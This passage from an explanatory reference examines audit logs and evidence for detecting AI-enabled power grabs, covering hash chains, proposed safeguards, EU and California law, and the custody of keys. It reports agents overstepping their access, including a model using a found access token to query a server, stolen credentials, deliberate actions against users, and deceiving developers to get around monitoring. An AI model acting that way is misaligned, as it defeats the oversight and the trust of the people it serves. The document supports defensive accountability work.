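Suppose the executive later edits entry 1 so that an agent seems to have made the request. The fingerprint of entry 1 changes, perhaps to e35a, and no longer matches the 7c1e stored in entry 2. The executive could recalculate entry 2 and then entry 3 to make the forged chain consistent, but its last fingerprint would no longer be 2fd9. An outside auditor who had received 2fd9 at 09:07 could then detect the forgery by comparing the two.

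The protection against tampering therefore comes mainly from the copy of the fingerprint held outside the company. A company that checks its own hash chain shows only that its log is internally consistent. How often the company sends out the latest fingerprint also matters, because entries written since the last one can still be changed without detection. If it sends one every hour, a plotter has up to an hour to alter an entry. If several outsiders receive fingerprints, they should compare them. Otherwise, the company could show different versions of the log to different outsiders.

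Even a perfect chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since someone deposited the fingerprint, not that they were true when they went in. If an agent stole the executive's password and made the request at 09:02, entry 1 accurately records that the executive's *account* asked for the rights. The chain preserves that entry even though it misleads readers about who made the request. In the arithmetic at the start of this reference, a change signed with an executive's credentials had a likelihood ratio of 30 if no AI could have stolen them and 3 if one could. Hash-chaining the log doesn't change the second figure. To raise it, the company would need stronger credentials, such as a physical key that a person has to touch.

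One incident in Anthropic's October report, as Park summarises it, involved Claude Mythos 5 and a local government's mapping site. Claude found an access token in the site's settings file and used it to request data directly from the server. Even a tamper-proof log on that server would have shown a valid token and no sign of misuse.

A chain also can't supply records of events that were never logged, such as an order the executive gave in person or agent actions the logging software doesn't cover.

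### What people have proposed

*AI-enabled coups* recommends several safeguards that would also produce evidence. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to audit models, along with their training data and code, for secret loyalties, and to share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power. They also want security strong enough to withstand senior executives, and access to the most capable systems for several independent groups. Shared access would limit a plotter and also help an investigator, because a second group with the same model could rerun it. They suggest that governments adopt rules on legitimate uses of AI and buy military systems from more than one supplier.

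In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles for managing agents. Traceable identity is a separate principle, which makes sense because logging an agent's actions in detail and identifying the agent are each of limited use without the other. The report puts both principles under design and development, not monitoring. This fits the incidents, where investigators could rarely reconstruct records that nobody had arranged to keep. The report also warns that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deploying businesses, cloud providers and open-source projects, so a complete trail will usually need records from several of them.

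Before the Hugging Face attack became public, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead inquiries into the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would examine how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and which training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

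METR asks that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see what changes. A full inquiry could take months, so METR suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

The list of questions, as The Decoder reports it, doesn't include whether a person directed the agents. But the access would be well suited to answering that, particularly the interviews and the training data, which the researchers in the Hugging Face case couldn't search. Adding the question would take little extra work, but it would have to be agreed before the investigation started, because OpenAI decided what those researchers could see.

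Outside scrutiny can help even before the reviewers start investigating. Anthropic found its missing transcripts and the fourth break-in because it was preparing files for METR.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, require companies to report some incidents. The AI Act also requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in policing, hiring and critical infrastructure.

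| Rule | What companies must keep or publish | When they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Originally from August 2026, but see below |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Documentation of serious incidents and possible remedies | Without undue delay | Since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from August 2026 |
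| SB 53 | A published safety framework, for large developers | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk duties. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay them until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

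None of these rules requires a company to keep or report evidence of whether a person directed the AI. The AI Act's logs are meant to help people spot risks and monitor the system. The Act specifies that logs must identify the people who checked the results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and it doesn't specify that logs must identify anyone else.

Some provisions come close to requiring these records. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to analysing the root cause of an incident, including the inputs that led to the harmful output, and to keeping the documentation for five years. Those inputs could include a human order, but a company could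 comply without identifying who wrote it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The same attack under close human direction may fall outside that definition, so a developer could have a reason to find that a person was in charge. The law doesn't require evidence of whether a person was in charge. An incident report has to state only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

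Its thresholds also exclude most of the incidents that investigators have learned from. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't qualify under that category. It might qualify under another, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring. The Philadelphia tip wouldn't qualify under any category.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are the part of the law most relevant to a power grab. Large developers must give certain safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must regularly share those reports with the company's officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Without that exception, an executive planning a power grab would be the first to hear about the complaint.

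The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or generally to research and testing before a product reaches the market. So a head of state with loyal combat robots and an executive with private research agents would both have good arguments that its logging rules didn't apply to them.

### Objections to keeping so much

A record of every instruction given to an AI system would include things people wouldn't put in an email. An employee might ask a model whether the chief executive's project is legal, or how to contact a regulator, and an executive planning a power grab would want to read that log. Tracing has the same problem, since an official could use canaries to unmask a journalist whose agent was collecting public records. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes accepting tracing requests only from authorised bodies and logging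 them for audit, but this wouldn't protect anyone from an authorised body that abuses its authority.

The best partial solution is to have the log record each time someone reads it, and to require more than one party's consent for access. An executive could still read the contents, but not secretly.

Companies also have some reason to worry about trade secrets, because transcripts can reveal how they train their models, and training data is among their most valuable property. Hash chains reduce this risk because the outside party needs only the fingerprints, which reveal nothing useful about the entries. But if the company deletes a log, the fingerprints can't replace it. They would show only that the records had existed and that the company could no longer produce them, which is suspicious but doesn't reveal who gave the order.

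Most of the effort goes into reading the records rather than storing them. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. An automated first stage cut the number to 9.2 million, which would still take a person about 77 years, so Anthropic had Claude review them. Companies will have to rely on AI for this work, even though a planted loyalty might also affect the AI investigator.

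These costs are a good reason not to keep everything, but a weaker reason not to keep the five kinds of record for systems that could do serious damage, such as agents with access to training, model weights or weapons. Logging senior staff's use of the strongest internal models should cost less, because few people are involved.

### Who should hold the log

| Holder | Main advantage | Main weakness | Poor choice if the suspect is |
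|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Has the records already and understands them | Can delete, select or delay | An executive |
| A regulator | Outside the company's control | One attractive target for hackers, and open to political pressure | A head of state |
| Several parties jointly | No single holder can read or destroy the log | Slower, and the parties may disagree | Someone with influence over most of them |

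Companies mostly keep the records themselves now. This can work tolerably when the company is honest, as Anthropic's disclosures suggest, but even then the Philadelphia police waited 81 days. It offers little protection against the people who run the company.

Having a regulator hold the records would fix that weakness, but government officials are among the people who might attempt a power grab. A complete record of what every AI company's staff and agents were doing would be very useful to them.

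Under joint custody, the company could encrypt a second copy of the log, store it elsewhere, and divide the key among three holders, such as an outside auditor, a regulator and a court, so that any two could open it. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being under the plotter's influence, the plotter would control at least two of them 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single holder. If each holder also has an independent 10% chance of losing their part of the key or refusing to cooperate, an honest investigator would be shut out 2.8% of the time. Requiring all three would reduce the plotter's chance to 0.1%, but the investigator would fail 27% of the time.

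Requiring two out of three holders therefore looks like a reasonable compromise, provided the holders are independent. The stored copies also need independent holders, because a plotter who can't read a log may destroy it instead.

It is hardest to keep the keyholders independent of a head of state, who may appoint the regulator, pressure the auditor and ignore the court. A foreign institution would probably have to hold part of the key to the military's logs, and few governments would allow that.
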